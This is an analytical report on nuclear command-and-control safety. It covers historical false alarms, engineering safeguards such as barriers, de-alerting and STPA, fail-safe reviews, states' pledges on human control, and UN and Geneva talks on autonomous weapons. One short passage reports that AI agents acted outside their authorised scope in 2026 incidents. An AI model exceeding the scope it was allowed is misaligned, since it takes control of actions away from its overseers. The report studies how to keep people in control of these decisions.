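In June 1980, such a summary of the sensor data might have hidden the senseless numbers and the differences between command posts, two of the clues that showed the alarm was false. The program that produced the summary would also have been a single point of failure for all the sensors. Keeping the original readings on screen beside the summary could preserve more of the evidence, but officers would need time to look at them.

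Mistakes in intelligence analysis are harder to trace than mistakes made closer to the launch decision, even though analysis may seem safer because it is further from that decision. Agahi points to the 2026 war against Iran, in which American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. She treats this as a warning about relying on machine assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The use of AI in the campaign does not by itself prove that AI selected the school.

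Accurate analysis could also be dangerous. If AI made it much easier to find submarines or mobile missiles, their owner could no longer count on them to survive an attack and would have more reason to launch on warning.

Designers also cannot rely on instructions alone to keep a program in an advisory role. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, acted outside their authorised scope. A program with no physical connection to the launch system cannot send a launch order, but its advice can still mislead the people who are able to send one.

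## Engineering rules that keep a critical decision with people

Engineers and arms control specialists recommend several rules for machines whose mistakes nobody can undo. One is to cut every connection between an advisory program and the launch system. Most of the rules come from industries where an unnecessary shutdown costs only money. They are harder to apply to nuclear weapons because nuclear-armed states also fear that a genuine order will not get through.

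### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons to work every time the proper authority orders their use, and never at any other time. Specialists call this the always/never problem. The Kirkpatrick Commission, a panel that reviewed American safeguards from 1990 to 1992, had a mandate to assess both "assurance against unauthorised use" and "timely, reliable execution when authorised" (Berghofer, *Guarding the unthinkable*, 2025).

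A safeguard for one of these demands usually strains the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer acting alone would launch without a valid order on one occasion in 1,000, and would fail to carry out a valid order on one occasion in 100. If two officers must act together and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrongful launch falls to one in a million. But the chance that a valid order fails rises from 1 per cent to

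1 − 0.99² ≈ 2 per cent

If a third officer is added and any two of the three can launch, the chance of a wrongful launch is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. A valid order fails only if at least two officers do not act, with a chance of about 3 × 0.01², or three in 10,000. Both chances are far lower than for one officer alone, but they hold only if the officers make mistakes independently, and all three might obey the same convincing false order.

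Orders sometimes fail to get through. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) describes 2015 tests of new satellite terminals for American nuclear forces in which some emergency messages never arrived and others arrived corrupted. Adding channels can help, but each new channel is another route for a false order.

### Show the measured state

Designers can avoid the mistake behind the light at Three Mile Island by measuring a valve's actual position. Better still, they can show the command and the measurement side by side, with an alarm when they disagree.

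The extra sensor needs its own wiring, power and testing, and it can be wrong, as the water gauge at Fukushima was. It may also measure something other than what the designers think. Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. When its legs unfolded during the descent, a sensor picked up the movement and briefly gave a false signal. The software took that signal as proof that the spacecraft had landed and shut down the engines too early, even though the legs and the software both met their requirements.

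### Ask for a different kind of evidence

In November 1979 and June 1980, officers recognised false alarms by checking sensors whose data had not passed through the faulty part of the system. A warning system should therefore require two sensors that work on different physical principles, and keep their data separate until it reaches a person.

One kind of sensor, used alone, picks up far too many possible attacks. According to Borja, controllers of the American infrared satellites told an interviewer that the satellites detected about 8,000 events a year, of which only 200, or one in 40, were missile launches, and hardly any launches are attacks.

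The main drawback is that waiting for radar confirmation uses up about half of a land-based missile's flight time. The rule can also become less reliable in a crisis. Arbatov, Belous and colleagues (2001), in *De-alerting Russian and US nuclear weapons*, point out that the people who run a warning system may then make its sensors more sensitive, for fear of missing an attack. If each of two independent sensors gives ten times as many false alarms as before, both will give false alarms together a hundred times as often. Officers who had learned to trust agreement between the sensors might not realise that it had become much weaker evidence of an attack.

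### Keep a physical barrier

AECL removed hardware interlocks from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A simple physical device can block a harmful command from the computer even if nobody foresaw the fault that caused it. For the most important functions, engineers add a backup of a different design, as they did at the Sizewell B reactor.

The designers of American nuclear bombs took this approach a long way. Leveson credits them with three principles:

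- **Isolation:** a barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the bomb.
- **Incompatibility:** a switch in the barrier closes only for a signal that lightning or a short circuit would almost never imitate.
- **Inoperability:** a part that the bomb needs in order to detonate fails in a fire before the barrier does, which leaves the bomb dead.

She cites the bomber accidents at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland, where no bomb produced a nuclear explosion. Those accidents are weak evidence for the complete design because they happened in 1966 and 1968, and American weapons did not have all three features until the late 1970s.

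Barriers add weight and maintenance, and sometimes they block an action that people need to take. People can also defeat them without meaning to. At Buncefield, the missing padlock kept a safety switch from working, and in 2003 an order to prepare the Patriot launchers removed the only thing stopping them from firing.

### Let silence mean inaction

A weapon should do nothing when it loses contact with its commanders. One of the first known uses of "fail-safe" in nuclear planning described this rule. In a 1958 memorandum that Berghofer quotes, the US Air Force's chief of staff explained that bombers could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a specific order. A bomber with a broken radio would therefore turn back. An enemy could also turn bombers back by jamming their radios, so planners who adopt this rule need communications that can survive an attack.

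Missile designers face a harder choice because a missile cannot turn back after launch. On 23 October 2010, five launch control centres at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles for just under an hour because a badly seated circuit card in one centre had jammed the channel they shared. The missiles correctly stayed in their silos during the outage.

But Borja points out a weakness in the arrangement. The missiles can also accept a launch command by radio from an aircraft, in case an attack destroys the ground centres. The ground centres normally block this route by sending a continuous signal, which they could not do during the failure. A launch was not close, because someone would still have had to imitate a valid command, but one safeguard was missing. Designers could not easily have avoided this, because if the block continued after the ground centres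 stopped transmitting, the aircraft could not launch the missiles when it was needed.

Another way to recover from a mistake is to fit missiles with a device that destroys them in flight. The Kirkpatrick Commission's staff considered five versions of this for every type of American nuclear missile and for bombs, according to *핵무기 페일 세이프 및 위험감소 연방자문위원회 1992년 최종 보고서 요약* (2026), a Korean-language summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. The names of two versions, "active enable" and "active destruct", suggest the same choice that Garwin faced between a missile that needs a signal to continue and one that needs a signal to stop. An enemy who obtained the destruct code could cancel a genuine retaliation. The government has not published the commission's recommendations.

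### Separate warning from launch

Kimball proposes "firebreaks", points at which a command system cannot proceed without human approval. He wants AI programs that help with warning to have no physical connection to launch authority, so a person would have to read the warning and pass on the decision. This separation matters because test data can reach live screens, as happened in November 1979.

Having a person carry information across an air gap takes time, the person may pass on a false warning, and malware can still cross the gap. In 2008 a computer worm reached secret and top-secret networks at the Pentagon, probably because an authorised user plugged in an infected memory stick. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges even though the computers controlling them had no internet connection. Borja also argues that old equipment is not secure just because it is old. Criminals were distributing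 ransomware on floppy disks in 1989, although generals have argued that nobody can hack a floppy disk.

### Two people and a code

A permissive action link is a coded lock that someone must open before a nuclear weapon can be used. Under the two-person rule, nobody can launch or detonate a weapon alone. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists both among its examples of fail-safe measures. The lock and the rule guard more against a thief or a rogue officer than against the kind of accident described so far.

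The United States first fitted such locks in the early 1960s to weapons in Europe, where allied forces had them close at hand. American launch crews now do not hold all the codes they need, so two officers who agreed to start a war could not do it by themselves. France applies a similar idea to whole organisations. According to Berghofer, it separates the chain of people who secure the weapons from the chain that would carry out an order to use them.

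A code can arrive late or not at all, and people who worry about that may weaken the lock. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, but the motive Blair described is plausible in an organisation that trains above all to launch on time.

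Neither safeguard helps if the American president believes a false alarm. The two-person rule also doesn't apply to the president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, Andreasen (2024) suggests limits on that authority as a possible further safeguard.

### Take missiles off alert

De-alerting means physically changing missiles so that nobody can launch them quickly. This gives people time to discover that an alarm is false. The conference on the false alarm of 3 June 1980 ended 32 minutes after the first wrong display, so a one-hour launch delay would have outlasted it.

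Arbatov and colleagues at the Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that Russia and the United States kept 3,500 to 4,000 warheads on high alert in 2001. Missiles in silos could launch about a minute after an order, and those on submarines within 15 minutes. They argued that Russia could more easily give up launch on warning if the United States took its weapons off high alert, because Russia had most of its weapons in silos and feared a disabling strike.

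During maintenance, technicians already insert extra pins or turn switches by hand so that a missile cannot launch. Borja notes that the United States could leave these safeguards in place every day. Crews would then have to visit each silo before a launch, which would take minutes to hours. The current American practice of aiming missiles at the ocean in peacetime adds no such delay and protects very little, because crews can change the target almost immediately.

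The strongest objection concerns a crisis in which both sides start to make their missiles ready again. Suppose each side has 50 disabled missiles, and a crew needs half an hour to ready one. A country with ten crews would finish in two and a half hours, while one with five crews would have only 25 missiles ready by then. The faster country might be tempted to strike, and the slower one would know it. A false alarm about the other side's preparations could then prompt an attack, as a false missile warning could now, although more slowly.

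Inspections and equal rates of preparation would reduce this danger. Submarines at sea would also reduce it, because neither country could then gain much by finishing its preparations first. De-alerting is therefore safest for countries that can retaliate without their silo-based missiles.

### A hazard analysis of a warning screen

Each rule above addresses a known kind of mistake. Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for dangerous combinations before they cause an accident. An analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, in which people and programs give commands and receive information about the results. Each person or program that gives commands relies on a model of the thing being controlled. A person's model is what he or she believes about it. An accident can happen when the model is wrong, even if every part works.

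For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon. The analyst then finds out how these cases could happen and writes a constraint that the design must satisfy.

In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used STPA to look for ways its interceptors might launch by mistake. Leveson explains the findings with an invented system, in which one danger was sending the command "Fire Enable" when there was no threat. In one scenario, operators had switched off every condition for removing old tracks, so the computer still counted targets that had long disappeared. In another, a test command could reach live interceptors shortly before the computer registered that they were connected. In a third, a delay on one channel made "Fire Enable" arrive after the "Fire Disable" meant to cancel it.

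The same steps apply to a missile-warning screen like those of 1979 and 1980. The duty officer receives information from the screen and reports to the leadership. One unsafe control action is:

*The duty officer reports a confirmed attack when no missiles are coming.*

The table lists ways the officer could come to believe the attack is real, with a constraint for each. They are drawn from the American false alarms and Leveson's scenarios.

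| Cause | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Exercise data appear on the live screen | The exercise computer has no connection to the live screen |
| A computer alters the numbers after the sensors send them | Every message carries an error check, and the officer can also read the sensors directly |
| The screen still shows a track that the sensors have lost | Each track shows the time of its last measurement, and old tracks look different |
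| Two reports that seem independent come from one source | The screen shows the source of each report and counts a shared source once |
| A cancellation arrives before the warning it cancels | Messages carry serial numbers, and the computer applies them in order |

Together these mean that the display as a whole must not show an attack as confirmed unless two kinds of sensor have each reported it directly and recently. This constraint is much more precise than a requirement to avoid false alarms, so an engineer can test a design against it.

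The analyst must then examine the opposite mistake, in which the officer fails to report a real attack. Deleting old tracks would remove some false ones, but it could also remove the track of a missile that had flown out of a radar's view. According to the table, the computer should therefore change how old tracks look instead of deleting them.

The analysis can still miss a cause. An analyst who thought only of faulty data would not write a constraint for cases like March 1980, when the missiles were real but part of a Soviet exercise. Such a constraint might require showing how uncertain the predicted landing area is. Leveson reports that STPA has outperformed older methods in evaluations, but she invented it and is not a neutral judge. Its clearest advantage is that it covers cases in which no part fails, such as the missing track conditions, which a method that considers only failures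 would miss.

### Less software, and better reasons to trust it

Leveson's first recommendation for nuclear command is to limit systems to the functions they need. Cars now contain more than 100 million lines of software, compared with about 70,000 in Sizewell B's protection system, and nobody can examine every interaction in a program as large as a car's. A system with fewer functions has fewer ways to do something its operators don't expect, such as replacing a dummy missile with a live one, as the naval aircraft's software did.

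Leveson also recommends that engineers:

- write the requirements before they start the design, instead of working them out as they build
- choose hardware over software where they can justify more trust in it
- leave out AI
- design systems in which an intruder who gets in still cannot do anything catastrophic
- give as much attention to management as to machinery, because organisations contribute to most well-studied disasters

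Her advice would reduce capability, and she doubts that the Pentagon will accept that. She also concedes that keeping software out of critical functions "will not be possible going forward", and she recommends methods such as STPA for the software that remains. The Space Shuttle's flight software had very few errors, which gives some support to the idea that discipline can make complex programs dependable, but NASA had to control every change closely for decades. Simple programs need care too, since the messages behind the alarms of June 1980 lacked basic error checks.

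NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* takes a different view of modernisation, concluding that the United States should emphasise innovation instead of replacing Cold War systems with new versions of the same designs. This argument has some merit, because old equipment becomes hard to repair and may never have had to meet modern security standards. The two positions are easiest to reconcile outside the critical path. A better satellite sensor can add evidence without adding a way to launch, but a new program that combines all the evidence could mislead everyone at once.

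### Do extra safeguards make a system safer?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and where trouble spreads faster than people can respond. Adding a safeguard to such a system adds parts and therefore interactions. Perrow's example was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where metal plates that engineers had added for safety came loose in 1966, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

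Scott Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He describes how Strategic Air Command kept a bomber in the air near the Thule radar to guard against false alarms. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or a line had failed. In January 1968 that bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber and detected a nuclear explosion, which together would have been almost perfect evidence of an attack.

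Sagan later added that redundancy changes people's behaviour. Each person may leave a problem to somebody else, as the captain of the Sides did when he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. Managers may also take more risk because of the added protection.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants to learn why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. On a carrier, several people watch each landing, even a junior sailor can call for it to stop, and crews train constantly. The researchers concluded that overlapping checks and a habit of reporting mistakes can make hazardous work highly reliable.

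Leveson and three colleagues criticised both schools in 2009. They said Perrow treated redundancy as almost the only way to engineer safety, when designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the connections between parts. They faulted the Berkeley school for confusing reliability with safety, as AECL had done with the Therac-25. They added that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, so that one mistake rarely spreads.

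Perrow and Sagan's warning is still more useful for nuclear command, although Leveson's criticisms are persuasive. Launch crews have never carried out a real nuclear order and can only rehearse, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew learns from thousands of real landings. The Air Force has also failed to learn from known mistakes. Borja reports that a loose circuit card had caused similar trouble in 1998, and that some of the recommended changes were still not in place when 50 missiles lost contact in 2010. The Air Force then spent more than $10 million on improvements.

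Safeguards that remove something from a system are preferable to those that add something. Unplugging a cable or pinning a missile creates few new interactions, whereas another automatic monitor has to communicate with the system it watches. But unplugging or pinning makes the response slower or less certain, which is why military planners tend to prefer the monitor.

### Independent fail-safe reviews

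An organisation that trains to launch on time may not be the best judge of how it could launch by mistake. In a fail-safe review, outsiders get access to secret information and look for weaknesses. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up the first American review at Senator Sam Nunn's urging, and former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick chaired it. Its members heard from experts outside the government, examined the system from an enemy's point of view and collected objections to their own staff's findings.

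The commission set out more than 50 steps in 1992, according to Andreasen, but most of its report remains secret. There is good evidence for one major result, which is that the Navy added coded locks controlled from outside to American missile submarines. NTI finds that the Navy finished this work in 1996 or 1997. The submarines had lacked such locks because the Navy wanted a crew that had lost contact to be able to retaliate. Little is public about the other steps, so nobody outside the government can say how much the review reduced the danger.

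Congress ordered a second review in a law passed in December 2021, and the reviewers finished in 2024. NTI says they briefed Congress. Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed that they had not yet done so and noted that the Trump administration had said nothing about the findings. NTI is more likely to know because it worked with Congress on the law, but the disagreement shows how little even an informed outsider can learn about the review.

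The United States is the only country known to have carried out such reviews. Nunn proposed in 2020 that every nuclear-armed state do the same, and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* records later workshops with partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain. The European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a joint statement by former officials and experts from many countries, repeated the call. It mainly argues that a state can review its own weapons without a treaty and without waiting for its rivals. But because each state reviews itself, its rivals cannot check whether the review was honest or led to any repairs.

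NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) proposes extending these reviews to AI. It argues that checking for a human in the loop is too weak a test, because AI may shape how leaders detect a threat and judge an enemy's intentions long before they have to decide. Past reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but NTI doubts that either assumption holds for AI. It adds that developers of the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

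The proposal is sensible, but the American approach would need two changes. A review would have to be repeated whenever an AI model changed in a way that could affect warning or advice. The first and second reviews ended thirty-two years apart, while a supplier may replace a model within months. Reviews would also have to cover more systems. The Biden administration described the second review as covering nuclear weapons, their command and communications, and the systems that warn of an attack. Reviewers who kept to that list could miss a flawed intelligence program whose reports had already led a president to expect an attack.

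## What states have promised about human control

Fail-safe reviews are internal to one government, but nuclear-armed states have also promised publicly that people will control their nuclear weapons, whatever role computers play. The Arms Control Association has collected such statements from seven of the nine states, all except Israel and North Korea. The promises sound alike but cover different things, and none includes a way for anyone outside the government to enforce it.

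### Control of the decision, or of the information too

Several of these pledges come from papers for the review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-armed states.

| Pledge | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint paper for the NPT conference |
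| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement after a meeting |
| US Congress, section 1638, 2024 | "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Policy statement in a law |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Government white paper |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Speech at a disarmament conference |
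| United States, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | National report for the NPT conference |
| Russia, 2026 | A "decisive role" for people "in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report for the NPT conference |
| Pakistan | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Reply to a UN resolution |

Suppose a learned program that filters satellite data wrongly reports 200 missiles, and a president who has seen no other evidence orders retaliation. The country would still have kept a promise like Biden and Xi's, or India's, because a person made the decision. The 2022 paper goes further because it also covers actions that inform the decision, including the program's report. But its phrase "human control and involvement" might require only that an officer read the program's summary aloud.

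The American wording has also changed. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report promises one "in all cases" for informing and executing them, but drops the reference to critical actions. On a strict reading, one person somewhere in the chain that informs the president would satisfy the new wording for that step. The officials who wrote it may not have intended any change.

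Russia's pledge of a "decisive role" for people has the widest scope and the vaguest content. Russia's warning system reportedly sends automatic alarms up the chain of command without waiting for operators to approve them. That would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, which Russia did not sign, but it is consistent with the pledge. So is Perimeter, in which leaders may give their permission well before anyone launches.

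China's white paper says people must take "ultimate responsibility". This wording makes someone accountable for an attack but doesn't guarantee that they had a real chance to stop it. Pakistan supports human control as a principle and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. It also joined the United States, Britain and France in endorsing the outcome of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeated the broader wording about informing decisions.

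### What section 1638 requires

Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 consists of a "sense of Congress", which is an opinion, and a statement of policy, though it looks the most binding of the pledges because Congress passed it as law. According to U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards covering how the weapons function, how crews check that orders are genuine, and the human actions that carry out a president's decision.

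Section 1638 creates no test, reporting duty or penalty, and it does not cover how the president comes to believe that an attack is under way. Congress also welcomed AI as a way to strengthen the security of early-warning networks, which is consistent with the section. Little in the section would stop an official from putting a machine-learning program between the sensors and the president.

Political promises are even easier to drop. Kimball points out that the first draft of a 2023 American declaration on military AI contained the 2022 wording on nuclear weapons, but the published versions do not. He also finds that the major nuclear states have held no sustained talks on how to put a human in the loop in practice. Scharre and Depp nevertheless call China's 2024 statement "a valuable first step" in their interview with War on the Rocks. It at least gives Chinese and American officials a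 public commitment to cite if a colleague proposes automatic launch.

### Why nuclear states opposed resolution 80/23

In December 2025 the UN voted on the General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually called resolution 80/23. It "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges all nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they put this into practice. The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands".

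The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, list France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the opponents, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. They also summarise the reasons:

- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had done so among themselves.
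- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar.
- Pakistan said the text ignored risks outside command systems, and differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose.

The Western objection is accurate, since the resolution mentions how AI could help disarmament and reduce nuclear risk but not how it could improve warning. It is still a weak reason to vote no, because the resolution does not forbid using AI to improve warning, and it cites the promise that France and Britain, which both opposed it, made in 2022. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear states wanted to stop even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct. That is plausible, since the resolution asks them to explain how human control works in practice, which their own pledges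 do not.

Russia wanted talks among the nuclear-armed states to come first, but its argument is weaker because those states are not holding them. The American position may also reflect a wider dislike of international rules on AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's warning against "a global governance regime", although the delegation was explaining its vote on a companion resolution about military AI in general. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

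A year later, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons made the same call for human control at a conference. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than at the UN. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on military AI in a television interview.

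Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the Trump administration's name for AI, "superintelligence". He added that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Taken literally, the first statement allows the machine to make the decision as long as people are involved, and the second allows autonomy in minor actions. Bessent was speaking off the cuff, so his exact words may not deserve much weight, but they were the American account of what the two leaders had agreed.

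China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control", but it did not mention the limits on military decisions that Bessent described. As Bessent described it, the agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement, but it adds little if Xinhua's version is complete.

Trump and Xi also held a three-way summit with Vladimir Putin that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports general statements about preventing nuclear war and low expectations for a major agreement.

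### The American rule for other weapons

For weapons in general, the main American rule is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people read it that way. American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings. A commander may exercise that judgment by choosing where and when a weapon can operate, and then let it select targets there by itself.

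The directive requires developers to test weapons realistically, against an enemy who adapts, and to test them again after changes. Operators must be able to understand the controls and see the system's status. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action normally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

Some weapons do not need this senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a ship or base against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one by one, as the automatic modes on Aegis and Patriot do. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive is department policy, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. LawAI notes that drafts of the fiscal 2027 defense act include provisions on autonomous weapons policy.

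A supplier can try to set a stricter limit. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose, which could include such weapons because American law and policy do not ban them. Anthropic's concern about reliability was reasonable, but a contract is a weak safeguard for the public because the military can buy from a company that sets looser limits.

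### Two more years of talks in Geneva

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been discussing international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The treaty restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

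The parties missed that goal. Their review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep working for two more years. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Løvold (2026) explains in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

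Arms-producing states took different positions. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, counts China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. Diplomats said the American delegation had looked for a compromise while Russia's had deliberately stalled.

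RBC-Ukraine also reports that during about 15 hours of editing at an earlier meeting, American and Russian delegates removed from the draft a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. It was one of the few provisions that specified what an armed force's human supervisor would have to do.

The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the next two years should clarify which weapons existing humanitarian law already allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Because every party must agree, one country can again block the result. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. That could be faster, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, and the United States and Russia have not joined the cluster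 munitions ban.

### What a useful pledge would say

"Human in the loop" describes a position in a procedure. The Patriot officer who asked for launchers to be made ready in 2003 was in the loop, and so was Captain Rogers on the Vincennes. To protect anyone, a pledge would also have to specify how long the person has, what evidence they see and what happens if they say no. For nuclear weapons it might read:

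*We will not launch on a warning until the person who decides has had ten minutes to examine direct readings from two kinds of sensor. If that person refuses or does not answer, nothing launches.*

In the thirty-minute timeline used earlier, a president who waits for radar has only seven or eight minutes to decide. A country that kept this promise would therefore have given up launch on warning, even against land-based missiles. This may be partly why governments prefer a phrase without numbers.

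The evidence clause would rule out relying on a single program that merges all the data, unless the decision-maker could also see the original readings. Kimball would extend the limits to planning and bar AI-assisted software from choosing nuclear targets, so that a president who refused one option would not be left only with others that a computer had also shaped.

The right to refuse is a weak safeguard if officers never use it. A state could test whether they would by mixing false alarms with realistic simulated attacks in exercises and counting how often officers accept the false ones. By the earlier reasoning about failure-free tests, officers would have to reject 44 false alarms in a row to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that they accept fewer than one in ten. They would probably accept more in a real crisis, because exercises cannot reproduce its fear and confusion. A government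 that ran these tests would still know far more about its human safeguard than one that had only written it into a report.

### Could another country check?

Inspectors can count missiles and bombers because they are large and take years to build, but whether a computer waits for approval may depend on one setting. A Patriot battery looks the same from outside whether or not it waits for approval, and its crew can change modes quickly. A state could show inspectors a launch computer that waits for a person and alter it after they left. It would also have good reasons to keep inspectors away, because anyone who learned how its command system worked might learn how to disable it.

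Other countries could check some of the physical measures that make a pledge believable. They could confirm that technicians had pinned missiles in their silos, or watch an exercise and time how long officers spent assessing a warning. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to an international body of experts on the AI tools in their command systems and the limits they place on those tools. The experts could not prove that a report was true, but they could ask about gaps and compare it with earlier reports.

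The history of unverified treaties is discouraging. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. But the temptation to cheat is different for nuclear launch. A country that secretly took people out of its launch decision would risk starting a war by mistake, and would bear much of that danger itself. The change also could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. The country might still do it for speed, or because it feared losing its leaders.

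A state that cheated on a treaty on autonomous weapons would gain a military advantage, because a drone that can choose its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio. A manufacturer could add that ability in a software update. The difficulty of verification is therefore a much stronger objection to such a treaty than to a pledge on human control of nuclear launch.

### Military advantage and Russia's dispute over words

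Opponents of binding rules also argue that a force that waits for people to decide will lose to one that does not. This is sometimes true in air defence, where a fast missile attack can leave only half a minute's warning. Negotiators could address this objection with an exception for defence against incoming missiles, like the one in the American directive, and keep stricter rules for attacks on people and on aircraft that might be civilian. The exception would have to be narrow, because a computer can mistake an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot system did in 2003.

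Some delegations in Geneva said that existing humanitarian law was enough. That law already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. It is much less specific about what a commander must know about a program before relying on it to make that distinction. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons need their own binding treaty and that countries can negotiate one in 15 months. Brazil's delegate added that the rules are already late because armies are using these weapons now.

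In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia called human control "an important constraint" on weapons with AI. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Russia has a point, since a treaty built on a vague phrase could allow as little real control as some Patriot crews had. However, Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for people is no easier to define. Countries usually settle the meaning of a treaty's terms by negotiating them, and Russia refused in Geneva to let the parties say that they would negotiate.
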